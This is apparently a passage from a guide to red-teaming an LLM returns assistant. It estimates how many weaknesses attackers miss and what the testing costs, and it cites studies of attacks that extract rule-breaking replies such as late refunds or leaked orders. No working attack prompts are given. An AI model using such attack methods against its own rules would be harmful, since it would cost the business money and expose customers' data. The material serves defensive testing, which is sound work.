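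A clean session is stronger evidence that a weakness is absent if the session was likely to find it. Suppose the six colleagues in the invented shop think there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant has a certain weakness. Four clean sessions should lower that to 19 per cent if each session had a 30 per cent chance of finding the weakness, but only to 45 per cent if each had a 5 per cent chance. A team can estimate what it misses in several ways. Each can mislead, but mostly for different reasons, so it helps to use more than one.

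### Findings per person-hour

The simplest measure is the number of new findings per person-hour of attacking. In the invented shop's first quarter, two attackers each spend 35 minutes in each of 12 sessions, for a total of 14 person-hours. They log 16 findings, or 1.1 per person-hour.

Meta used a similar measure for Llama 2 in 2023. Over several months, experts attacked each new internal version, and Touvron and colleagues counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a reply that broke the rules. For the smallest model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the average time an expert needed to find a successful prompt rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. The team also replayed the successful prompts from earlier rounds, and each new version rejected 90 per cent of them on average.

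The model probably did become harder to break. But the hourly figure would also fall if the experts got bored or ran out of ideas, and the replayed prompts only test attacks somebody already thought of. An outsider can help the shop tell which has happened. If a newcomer finds weaknesses at the old rate while the six colleagues find almost none, the colleagues are bored or out of ideas.

The figure can also rise when attackers repeat the same trick. Meta counted prompts, so an expert could have raised the count by rewording one successful prompt many times. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated attacker found four kinds of weakness in an AI agent in its first 20 runs. By 100 runs it had many more successful attacks but had found no new kinds of weakness. A team should therefore merge duplicates before calculating the figure.

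Hours are also a poor basis for comparing testers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that professional testers each found between 3 and 13 valid weaknesses and that the time they spent actively typing did not correlate with their success.

In the second quarter, the invented shop logs 6 findings in 14 hours, down from 16 in the same amount of time the quarter before. If nothing had changed, 22 findings would split at least this unevenly only about 5 per cent of the time, so the drop is probably real. The team can't tell from these counts whether the assistant or the attackers changed.

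### Overlap between two attackers

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two attackers who search separately. If one finds n₁ weaknesses, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose that over the shop's first quarter, the first attacker on the rota found 12 weaknesses and the second found 10, 6 of which the first also found. The second attacker therefore found half of the first one's 12. If the second attacker found half of all the weaknesses, the total is 20. The team knows of 16, so about 4 remain unseen.

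This formula only works if the attackers search independently and every weakness is equally easy to find. Colleagues who think alike break the first condition. Suppose the assistant has 40 weaknesses, and 20 of them depend on tricks that neither attacker would ever think of. Of the other 20, one attacker finds 12 and the other finds 10, and 6 of these are found by both. Together they have found 16. The formula estimates a total of 20, which would leave 4 unseen, but 24 remain.

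AI systems that review code for security flaws have a similar problem. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 code changes with known flaws. Four of the models each found about three-quarters of the flaws, and the weakest found about a third. If their misses had been independent, less than one flaw should have got past all eight, but 23 did. People may differ more than models do, but six colleagues who look after the same prompt share a lot of assumptions.

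Differences in how hard weaknesses are to find also push the estimate down, because both attackers find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with known defects, which NASA software professionals had read separately. The estimates were typically too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four readers. With four or five readers, the recommended versions had a median error of 5 to 16 per cent, although individual estimates varied widely.

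The shop's figure therefore means "probably at least 20". It also depends on how the team merges duplicates. If the recorder had treated one shared finding as two weaknesses, m would be 5, the estimated total would be 24, and the estimated number unseen would rise from 4 to 7. If the attackers find no weaknesses in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. That can happen because many weaknesses remain, or because the attackers agreed beforehand to try different approaches.

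Once a quarter, the shop could have four people attack the same charter separately. It could then estimate the total number of weaknesses, including those nobody found, with a simple formula called the first-order jackknife. With four people, the formula takes the number of different weaknesses found and adds three-quarters of the number that only one person found. If the four find five different weaknesses, and four of these were found by only one person each, the estimate is 5 + 0.75 × 4, or 8.

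The team should count overlap only within a session. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that the method suits code that stays the same and may lose its value when developers change the code quickly. In the shop, a defender may repair a weakness before the next week's attackers can find it.

### Planted weaknesses

A more direct test is to hide known weaknesses in the test copy and count how many the attackers find. If they find 6 of 10, their estimated chance of finding a weakness is 0.6. Dividing the 16 real findings by 0.6 gives about 27 weaknesses in total, 7 more than the overlap estimate.

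Even 27 may be too low. Briand and colleagues credit Harlan Mills with proposing planting defects in software in 1972, and cite a later objection by John Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Restoring weaknesses that the team has already repaired would make the planted ones more realistic, but colleagues may remember them, and the set would include only weaknesses that somebody was able to find. The sample is also small, since finding 6 of 10 planted weaknesses is consistent with a true detection chance anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

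Ten planted weaknesses are too many for one session, because an attacker has time for only about three serious attempts and would miss most of them, however skilled. AI attackers have a different problem, in that they find a smaller share of the flaws when a target contains more of them. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one model found 91 per cent of flaws in C programs when each file contained one, but only 39 per cent when each contained nine. The invented shop should plant one weakness in each of ten sessions, always on the harm named in the charter.

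The result also depends on how much help the attackers get. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a small program with nine planted flaws. An automated system found all nine when it could use ready-made search patterns and other aids. The same model found none when it worked without them and had to produce a crash as proof. In the shop, a hint about where to look would similarly help the attackers find more. The six colleagues should know that some sessions contain planted flaws, but the attackers shouldn't know which sessions.

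A developer who is free can hide the planted flaw and tell only the recorder about it. If an attacker finds it early, the recorder says so and the attack continues, so the test doesn't use up the whole session. Afterwards, the developer removes the flaw and checks that it never reached the live assistant.

The team must also decide beforehand what counts as finding a plant. In 68 per cent of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the model pointed to a file containing the flaw but explained the flaw wrongly. Similarly, an attacker who writes "it seems confused about dates" has not found a missing date check. If an attack gets a refund, the recorder can repeat it on a copy of the prompt without the plant. If it still works, the attacker has found a real weakness but not the plant.

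### New kinds of finding over time

A discovery curve plots the total number of kinds of weakness found so far against hours of attack. It usually rises quickly and then flattens. In the invented shop, attackers find five kinds in the first four sessions, three more in the next four, and one more in the last four.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a way to read such curves from ecology. The chance that the next test reveals something new is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of tests, n. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. Using the number of kinds seen exactly twice, f₂, the estimated total is

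kinds found + f₁² / (2 × f₂),

leaving out a small correction that hardly matters when there are many tests.

Suppose the shop's automated attacker makes 2,000 attempts overnight on one unchanged copy and finds nine kinds of weakness, four of them once and two twice. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 4 in 2,000, or 1 in 500. The estimated total is 9 + 16/4, or 13 kinds.

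The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide. Böhme ran a tool that feeds a program millions of generated inputs and recorded each new path through the code. Between hour 12 and hour 24, the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path fell about ninefold. Yet the last new path was 18 minutes old at hour 12 and only 31 seconds old at hour 24, which might suggest that discovery was speeding up. A team can make the same mistake by relaxing after three quiet weeks or panicking after one finding.

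The estimate covers only weaknesses that this attacker could find. A tool that never writes a delivery note will produce a flat curve even if every delivery note is dangerous. The formulas also work poorly for weekly sessions. The team repairs what it finds, so most kinds of weakness appear only once and the estimate of what remains is too high. For these sessions, it is better to plot the curve and see whether it jumps when an outsider attacks or the charter names a new route. A jump means the curve had flattened because the attackers had run out of ideas.

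There is little direct evidence about the usual shape of such curves for LLM applications. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that published catalogues of LLM errors give only final counts.

Stopping as soon as a weekly estimate looks low enough is also a problem, because the estimate will eventually look low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid however often a team checks it. The basic version assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it would suit a random sample of the shop's customer chats but not attack sessions, which are deliberately unlike ordinary use. The method can correct for a known difference between tests and real use, but nobody knows how likely a colleague is to think of a particular trick.

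### Incidents that the log had foreseen

Real incidents test the whole routine, including the choice of harms. The team checks whether the log already contained the weakness behind each incident, then calculates the share of incidents for which it did. If four customers got forbidden results in the first quarter and the log already contained the weaknesses behind three of those incidents, the share is 75 per cent.

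The number of unforeseen incidents is more useful than the share, because the share also depends on how many known weaknesses the team has repaired. Those three customers raised the share by exploiting weaknesses that the team knew about but hadn't yet repaired. If a team repairs everything it finds, the share will be low because only unforeseen incidents are left.

The count also misses incidents that nobody reports. A customer who sees a stranger's address might complain, but one who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to. The shop can search its refund records for payments made after the 30 days, but a misquoted policy leaves no such record.

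Public incident lists can suggest harms to add, but they are a poor guide to how often those harms occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes, and that people seldom report the controls that worked.

### Success rates from different sessions

A fall in the attack success rate from 40 to 10 per cent between sessions may not mean the prompt has improved. A developer may have tried to get late refunds in the first session, and a newcomer may have tried to get orders disclosed in the second. Attackers also repeat what works and drop what doesn't, so the rate partly depends on when they changed approach.

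The choice of attacker alone can make a large difference to a session's results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested several AI models on the same unchanged system. One fully broke in on 85 per cent of its runs and another on 56 per cent. The second took a different path in 98 of 100 runs, so it might be the better choice for finding new weaknesses.

The judge's errors can make two systems appear to fail at different rates when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail in half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90 per cent of the failures but also marks 30 per cent of the safe replies as failures, so the measured failure rate is 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent of the failures and wrongly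 marks 16 per cent of the safe replies, so the measured rate is 46 per cent.

The number of attempts also has to match, as in a retest, so the shop should compare success rates only for a fixed set of attacks that a script repeats under the same conditions.

### The quarterly review

The product manager can put all of this on one page. This is the invented shop's page after two quarters:

| Measure (invented example) | First quarter | Second quarter | Caution |
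|---|---|---|---|
| Attack time | 14 person-hours | 14 person-hours | Excludes time lost to a broken test copy |
| New findings | 16 (1.1 per person-hour) | 6 (0.4 per person-hour) | Boredom lowers the figure too |
| Overlap estimate | 20 weaknesses, 4 unseen | 12 weaknesses, 6 unseen | The second estimate depends on one shared finding |
| Planted weaknesses found | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Plants are probably easier to find than real weaknesses |
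| New kinds of weakness | 9 | 2 | Covers only the routes attacked |
| Unforeseen incidents | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Customers rarely report undeserved refunds |

The team then looks for a pattern across several rows:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer findings, plants found as often as before, few unforeseen incidents | The assistant is stronger on the harms tested | Move to harder harms, then consider fewer sessions |
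| Fewer findings and fewer plants found | The attackers are missing more | Bring in new attackers and try new routes |
| Many findings but no new kinds | The repairs block individual tricks and leave the cause | Move the repair into code or remove a permission |
| High overlap and several unforeseen incidents | The attackers think alike | Invite an outsider who hasn't read the log |
| Low overlap between attackers who chose their approaches freely | Many weaknesses probably remain | Spend more sessions on that harm |
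| Incidents that were already in the log | Repairs take too long | Use session time for repairs |
| Incidents involving a harm that isn't on the list | The list is incomplete | Add the harm and write a charter for it |

The shop's second quarter fits the second pattern. If the assistant had only become stronger, the attackers should still have found about six of the ten planted weaknesses. They found three, which is weak evidence on its own because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But unforeseen incidents also rose. Dividing the findings by the share of planted weaknesses found gives a rough estimate of 27 weaknesses in the first quarter and 20 in the second. That is a fall of only about a quarter, while findings fell by more than 60 per cent.

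The product manager should therefore not treat the quiet quarter as a reason to hold fewer sessions. The new detection chance of 0.3 matches the guess used to set the current calendar, so the weekly hour can stay. An outsider replaces one attacker in the next two sessions, and the charters for those sessions cover the routes of the three unforeseen incidents. If the outsider quickly finds new kinds of weakness, the team should keep changing its attackers more often. If the outsider finds the planted weaknesses but nothing new, there will be much stronger evidence that the assistant has improved.

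## What the routine costs

The routine for the returns assistant takes about ten person-hours a week, which costs roughly $42,000 a year at US wages. Half the time goes to sorting, fixing and retesting what the attackers find, so holding fewer sessions saves less than a manager might expect.

### Hours and wages

The hours in this table are invented, but they follow from the rota and the repair process described earlier.

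| Item (invented example) | Person-hours a week | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Session with two attackers, a defender and a recorder | 4 | Number of sessions |
| Preparation (charter, isolation check, reading old findings) | 1 | Number of sessions |
| Triage after the session | 1 | Number of findings |
| Fixing and retesting | 4 | Number of findings |
| Total | 10 | |

The six colleagues set aside an hour each, so the remaining four of the ten hours have to come out of their other work. If the team skips six weeks a year for holidays and the busiest sales periods, the routine takes 460 person-hours over 46 weeks.

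The median information security analyst in the United States earned $62.11 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) reports that insurance, paid leave and other benefits made up 31.5 per cent of the hourly cost of full-time staff in private companies in June 2026. Dividing $62.11 by 0.685, the share that goes to wages, gives a total cost of about $91 an hour, or $41,900 for the 460 hours.

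The choice of occupation hardly changes the total. Using the median salary for software developers and testers, $134,040, would add about $1,400. The total leaves out office space, equipment and management, but it also counts the two customer service colleagues at a security analyst's salary, which is probably more than they earn.

Setup adds about $5,500 to the first year's cost if a developer needs 60 hours to build the test copy, the stand-in refund tool and the retest script.

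### What fewer sessions save

In its first quarter, the invented shop held 12 sessions and logged 16 findings. It spent four hours a week on repair and one on triage, which averages three hours to fix and retest each finding and 45 minutes to triage it. A session takes five person-hours ($455) even with no findings, and each finding adds 3.75 person-hours ($341).

Holding sessions less often reduces the first cost proportionally. The effect on the second cost is less certain, because a team that attacks half as often may still find most of the same weaknesses, but later. The table shows both extremes.

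| Interval (invented example) | Sessions and preparation | Total if the team finds as many weaknesses | Total if findings fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 230 hours | 460 hours ($41,900) | 460 hours ($41,900) |
| Every two weeks | 115 hours | 345 hours ($31,400) | 230 hours ($20,900) |
| Every four weeks | 58 hours | 288 hours ($26,200) | 115 hours ($10,500) |

Moving to one session every two weeks saves at least a quarter of the cost. Any further saving comes from leaving weaknesses undiscovered, and those may cost the shop money later when customers find them.

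The total hours can also fall while the schedule stays the same. In the second quarter, the shop logged only 6 findings, so its total fell from 120 hours to about 83, while the cost of each finding rose from $680 to $1,250. The planted weaknesses suggested that the attackers had started to miss more, so a manager would be wrong to welcome the lower total or cancel the sessions over the higher cost per finding on those figures alone.

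### What outside attackers cost

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of paid red-teaming at OpenAI. The company trained its GPT-5-Mini model to follow an application's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. It then paid 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to doctorates, to try to make the model break simple rules such as never revealing a PIN.

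Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. On top of base pay, each combination had a bounty of $30 per assigned worker, shared among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers, so the bounty was usually $510. Splitting the bounty rewards people for attempting hard tasks, because fewer winners share the money, and gives them a reason to keep their tricks to themselves. It should also discourage the mass-produced jailbreaks that troubled the DEF CON judges.

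| System attacked | Average attempts per task | Success rate | Bounty per success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 36.2% | $83 |
| Model after training | 52 | 11.7% | $256 |
| Trained model with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | $423 |

The last column divides $30 by the success rate. It leaves out base pay and assumes that at least one worker succeeded on every combination. By this estimate, a success against the best-protected system cost five times as much as one against the original model. A company that improves its assistant should therefore expect each new finding to cost more, even if its attackers are as skilled as before.

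The output monitor is a second copy of the model that checks each reply for broken rules. The drop from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent is a drop from about 31 successful attacks to 19, which could still be chance. The monitor also has to read every reply to customers, so its running cost grows with traffic.

Professional testers charge by the day. *G Cloud 14* (2026), a supplier's price list for British public bodies, lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 for an eight-hour day and a red-team engagement at £1,800. The same supplier charges £1,200 for a conventional penetration test, so the AI version costs a third more. The *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) lists an AI red-teaming assessment at £1,000 to £1,350, presumably also per day. Buyers may be able to negotiate these list prices.

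If a pound is worth $1.30, a day at £1,600 costs $2,080, or $260 an hour, almost three times the hourly cost of the shop's own time. The outsider also spends part of the first day learning how the assistant works, though a good charter and a working test copy shorten this.

The British government paid £160,750 before tax for a larger project, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024). The notice does not give the number of days, and the department awarded the contract without competition because it believed only one supplier could do the work. The price is therefore a poor guide for a retailer with one assistant.

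For comparison, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also published a £150,000 contract for conventional penetration tests of up to 20 applications a year. If the contract ran for one year and covered all 20, each test cost £7,500, or about six days at the supplier's £1,200 day rate. A company that needs both kinds of test should budget for them separately.

### Automated attacks and the people who read the results

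Automated attacks cost much less than attacks by people. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) spent an estimated $2.80 on 42 automated attacks against six commercial and open models, or $0.067 per attack. About $0.046 of that $0.067 went on replies from the models under attack, and the rest went on the attacking model. The estimate doesn't include the three other models that judged the replies, so the full cost was higher.

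At these prices, an overnight search with 2,000 attempts would cost the shop about $134. After each change, replaying its 22 old findings 14 times each would cost about $14 and needs no attacking model. Replaying each finding 100 times before switching to a new model would cost about $100. The shop's actual costs will differ because its assistant receives a page of instructions and the results of its tools with every message.

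Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate the cost per weakness in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Computing cost about $12.50 for each weakness their tool found in an open OpenAI model, and they estimate that the tool saved 3.9 hours of labour per validated weakness, or about $355 at $91 an hour.

The estimate needs some caution, because the hours may only restate how many weaknesses each side found. With the same number of queries, the tool found 47 and three human experts found 12, a ratio that is also 3.9. The $12.50 covers only computing, and experts still had to confirm the results. When Wei and colleagues doubled the tool's limit from 1,000 prompts to 2,000, it found only 49 weaknesses instead of 47.

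Suppose the shop's overnight search did as well and produced 47 genuine findings. At three hours each, the repairs would take 141 hours. The shop has four hours a week for them, so the queue would last 35 weeks, and the $355 saved on each discovery would not shorten it. Merging findings that share a cause would help a lot, since 47 successful attacks might have only ten causes, but even ten repairs would take more than seven weeks.

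People also have to sort real findings from false alarms. In a small trial, AMT-X's judges wrongly flagged about 36 per cent of 14 harmless items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 65 per cent. Suppose an overnight search for misquoted policies produces 2,000 replies, of which 1,900 are harmless. At 36 per cent, the judges would raise 684 false alarms. Reading each for one minute would take more than eleven hours and cost over $1,000, compared with $134 for the search.

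A search for late refunds takes much less time to review, because the stand-in tool records which attacks worked. The shop should aim its automated attacks mostly at harms that can be recorded this way. It should also stop each search after, say, five distinct findings, and start another only once the defender has fixed them. A spending limit alone won't protect the team's time, because $134 of automated attacks can create months of work.

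### Costs that no invoice shows

After a session, people need time to get back into their earlier work. If each of the four participants loses 15 minutes per session, the shop loses another 46 hours a year, worth about $4,200. Holding the session first thing in the morning or straight after lunch should reduce the loss.

The log takes up almost no storage space, but the access checks and deletions it needs might take an hour a month, or $1,100 a year.

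The cost of strain on staff is harder to estimate. Sessions on disturbing material need the breaks and follow-up described earlier, which take paid time, and a colleague who dreads the next session may work less well for the rest of the week. These costs don't appear in a budget until someone asks to leave the rota or resigns. The shop can avoid most of the strain by scheduling such sessions only when its ranked list of harms justifies them.

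The false refusals a repair causes can cost as much as the weakness it fixes. In the earlier example, a hasty repair stopped five attempts a month to get a late refund but turned away 20 honest customers. If the average refund is $60, the repair saves at most $300 a month. If each of the 20 customers then takes 15 minutes of a colleague's time, that adds up to five hours, or $270 at $54 an hour, the average cost of full-time private-sector staff according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of those customers will also shop elsewhere next time.

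A team that measures only resistance to attacks can also end up preferring the worse model when training. OpenAI's training data included examples that penalise needless refusals. When Guo and colleagues left these out, the model's average score for resisting attacks rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but its score for answering permitted requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

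Adding more safeguards also has drawbacks. In tests by Wei and colleagues, combined defences blocked more attacks but needed more computing and could raise more false alarms. Guo and colleagues found that extra safeguards mostly helped the weaker, untrained model. On the trained model, small gains in resistance came with larger losses in general ability, and some safeguards reduced both.

### Three budgets

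The table shows what a year of the routine costs three organisations. The team of three has an attacker, a defender and a recorder, who swap roles, and it expects 20 findings a year. The company with 30 applications employs four full-time attackers, has its product teams make the repairs, and expects 20 findings per application.

| Yearly budget (invented examples) | Team of three | Returns assistant | Company with 30 applications |
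|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Every two weeks | Every week | Continuous |
| Sessions and preparation | 92 hours | 230 hours | 7,360 hours, including triage and log upkeep |
| Triage and repair | 75 hours | 230 hours | 1,800 hours, repairs only |
| Interruptions, log upkeep and reading automated results | 29 hours | 82 hours | Included above |
| Staff cost at $91 an hour | $17,800 | $49,300 | $833,600 |
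| Automated attacks | $200 | $2,400 | $72,000 |
| Outside testers at $2,080 a day | $2,100 (1 day) | $8,300 (4 days) | $83,200 (40 days) |
| Total | $20,100 | $60,000 | $988,800 |

The shop's routine costs $60,000, including the indirect hours, automated attacks and an outside tester. Its two attackers spend 54 hours a year attacking, about a tenth of the staff time.

The team of three spends a third as much, but it has only one attacker per session, so it loses a second person's ideas and can't use the overlap between two attackers' findings to estimate what it missed. It uses automation only to replay old findings, because three people couldn't keep up with the results of overnight searches. The outside tester's single day is the team's only independent check, so that day should go to the most damaging harm.

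The large company spends about $33,000 per application, a little over half of what the shop spends. If its attackers spend a third of their time attacking, as Bach's testers did, each application gets about 82 hours of attack a year. That is more than the returns assistant gets, because specialists don't need a defender and a recorder in the room the whole time they work. Dividing those hours equally among applications would be wasteful. Most should go to applications that can move money or read personal data, while one that only answers questions about opening hours may need only a test before each release.

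### The cost of a failure

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a small sum. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

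The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used an LLM. The ruling still matters to a retailer, because the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The chatbot misstated a policy to an honest customer, a kind of mistake that the invented shop ranks near the bottom of its list.

The award is less than the shop spends on its routine in a week. Air Canada's staff must also have worked on the case, and the airline must have received a lot of bad publicity, but there is no official figure for either. One such ruling a year would not justify $60,000 of red teaming.

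Late refunds don't justify it either. Five successful attempts a month at $60 each would cost the shop $3,600 a year. The shop would need to prevent 1,000 late refunds a year to cover its budget, which is possible only if a trick spreads. Repairing F-001 was still a good investment, since the date check cost about $341 and pays for itself once it prevents six late refunds.

The case for the full budget therefore depends on the risk of disclosing other customers' orders. Suppose a large leak would cost the shop $600,000 in legal advice, notifications and lost customers. The routine pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a leak by ten percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible in a year when the team finds something like F-003, which let anyone look up any order, but much less plausible once the order lookup checks who is asking. A product manager who can't name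 a possible loss of this size should start with the three-person team's budget.

### What to cut first

The easiest way to cut the cost is to have the defender join at minute 40, which saves 31 hours, or $2,800, a year. The charter already defines success, so the attackers seldom need the defender before the write-up. The defender learns less from reading the log than from watching the attack, but can spend the saved time on repairs.

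Overnight searches cost little to run, but results that nobody has time to review give the false impression that somebody has tested the assistant.

The third cut is to sessions on low-ranked harms. The shop spends about 15 sessions a year on its three lesser harms. Reducing these to four saves 55 hours of sessions and preparation, or $5,000. Sessions on late refunds and the disclosure of orders stay as scheduled. This is better than moving all sessions to a two-week interval, which would double the time that the worst weaknesses stay open.

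The second attacker's role should be one of the last things to cut. Dropping it saves only $4,200 a year, and giving the first attacker more time probably wouldn't make up for the loss.

Any budget should keep repairs, retests and sessions before a release. By the time a problem is logged, the team has already done the work of finding it.

A company that can't afford even the smallest routine can remove the assistant's refund tool and have people approve every payment. At three minutes for each of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests, approval would take 600 hours a year and cost about $32,400 at the average rate of $54 an hour. That is more than the whole budget of the team of three, so manual approval makes most sense for an assistant that handles few refunds or very large ones.
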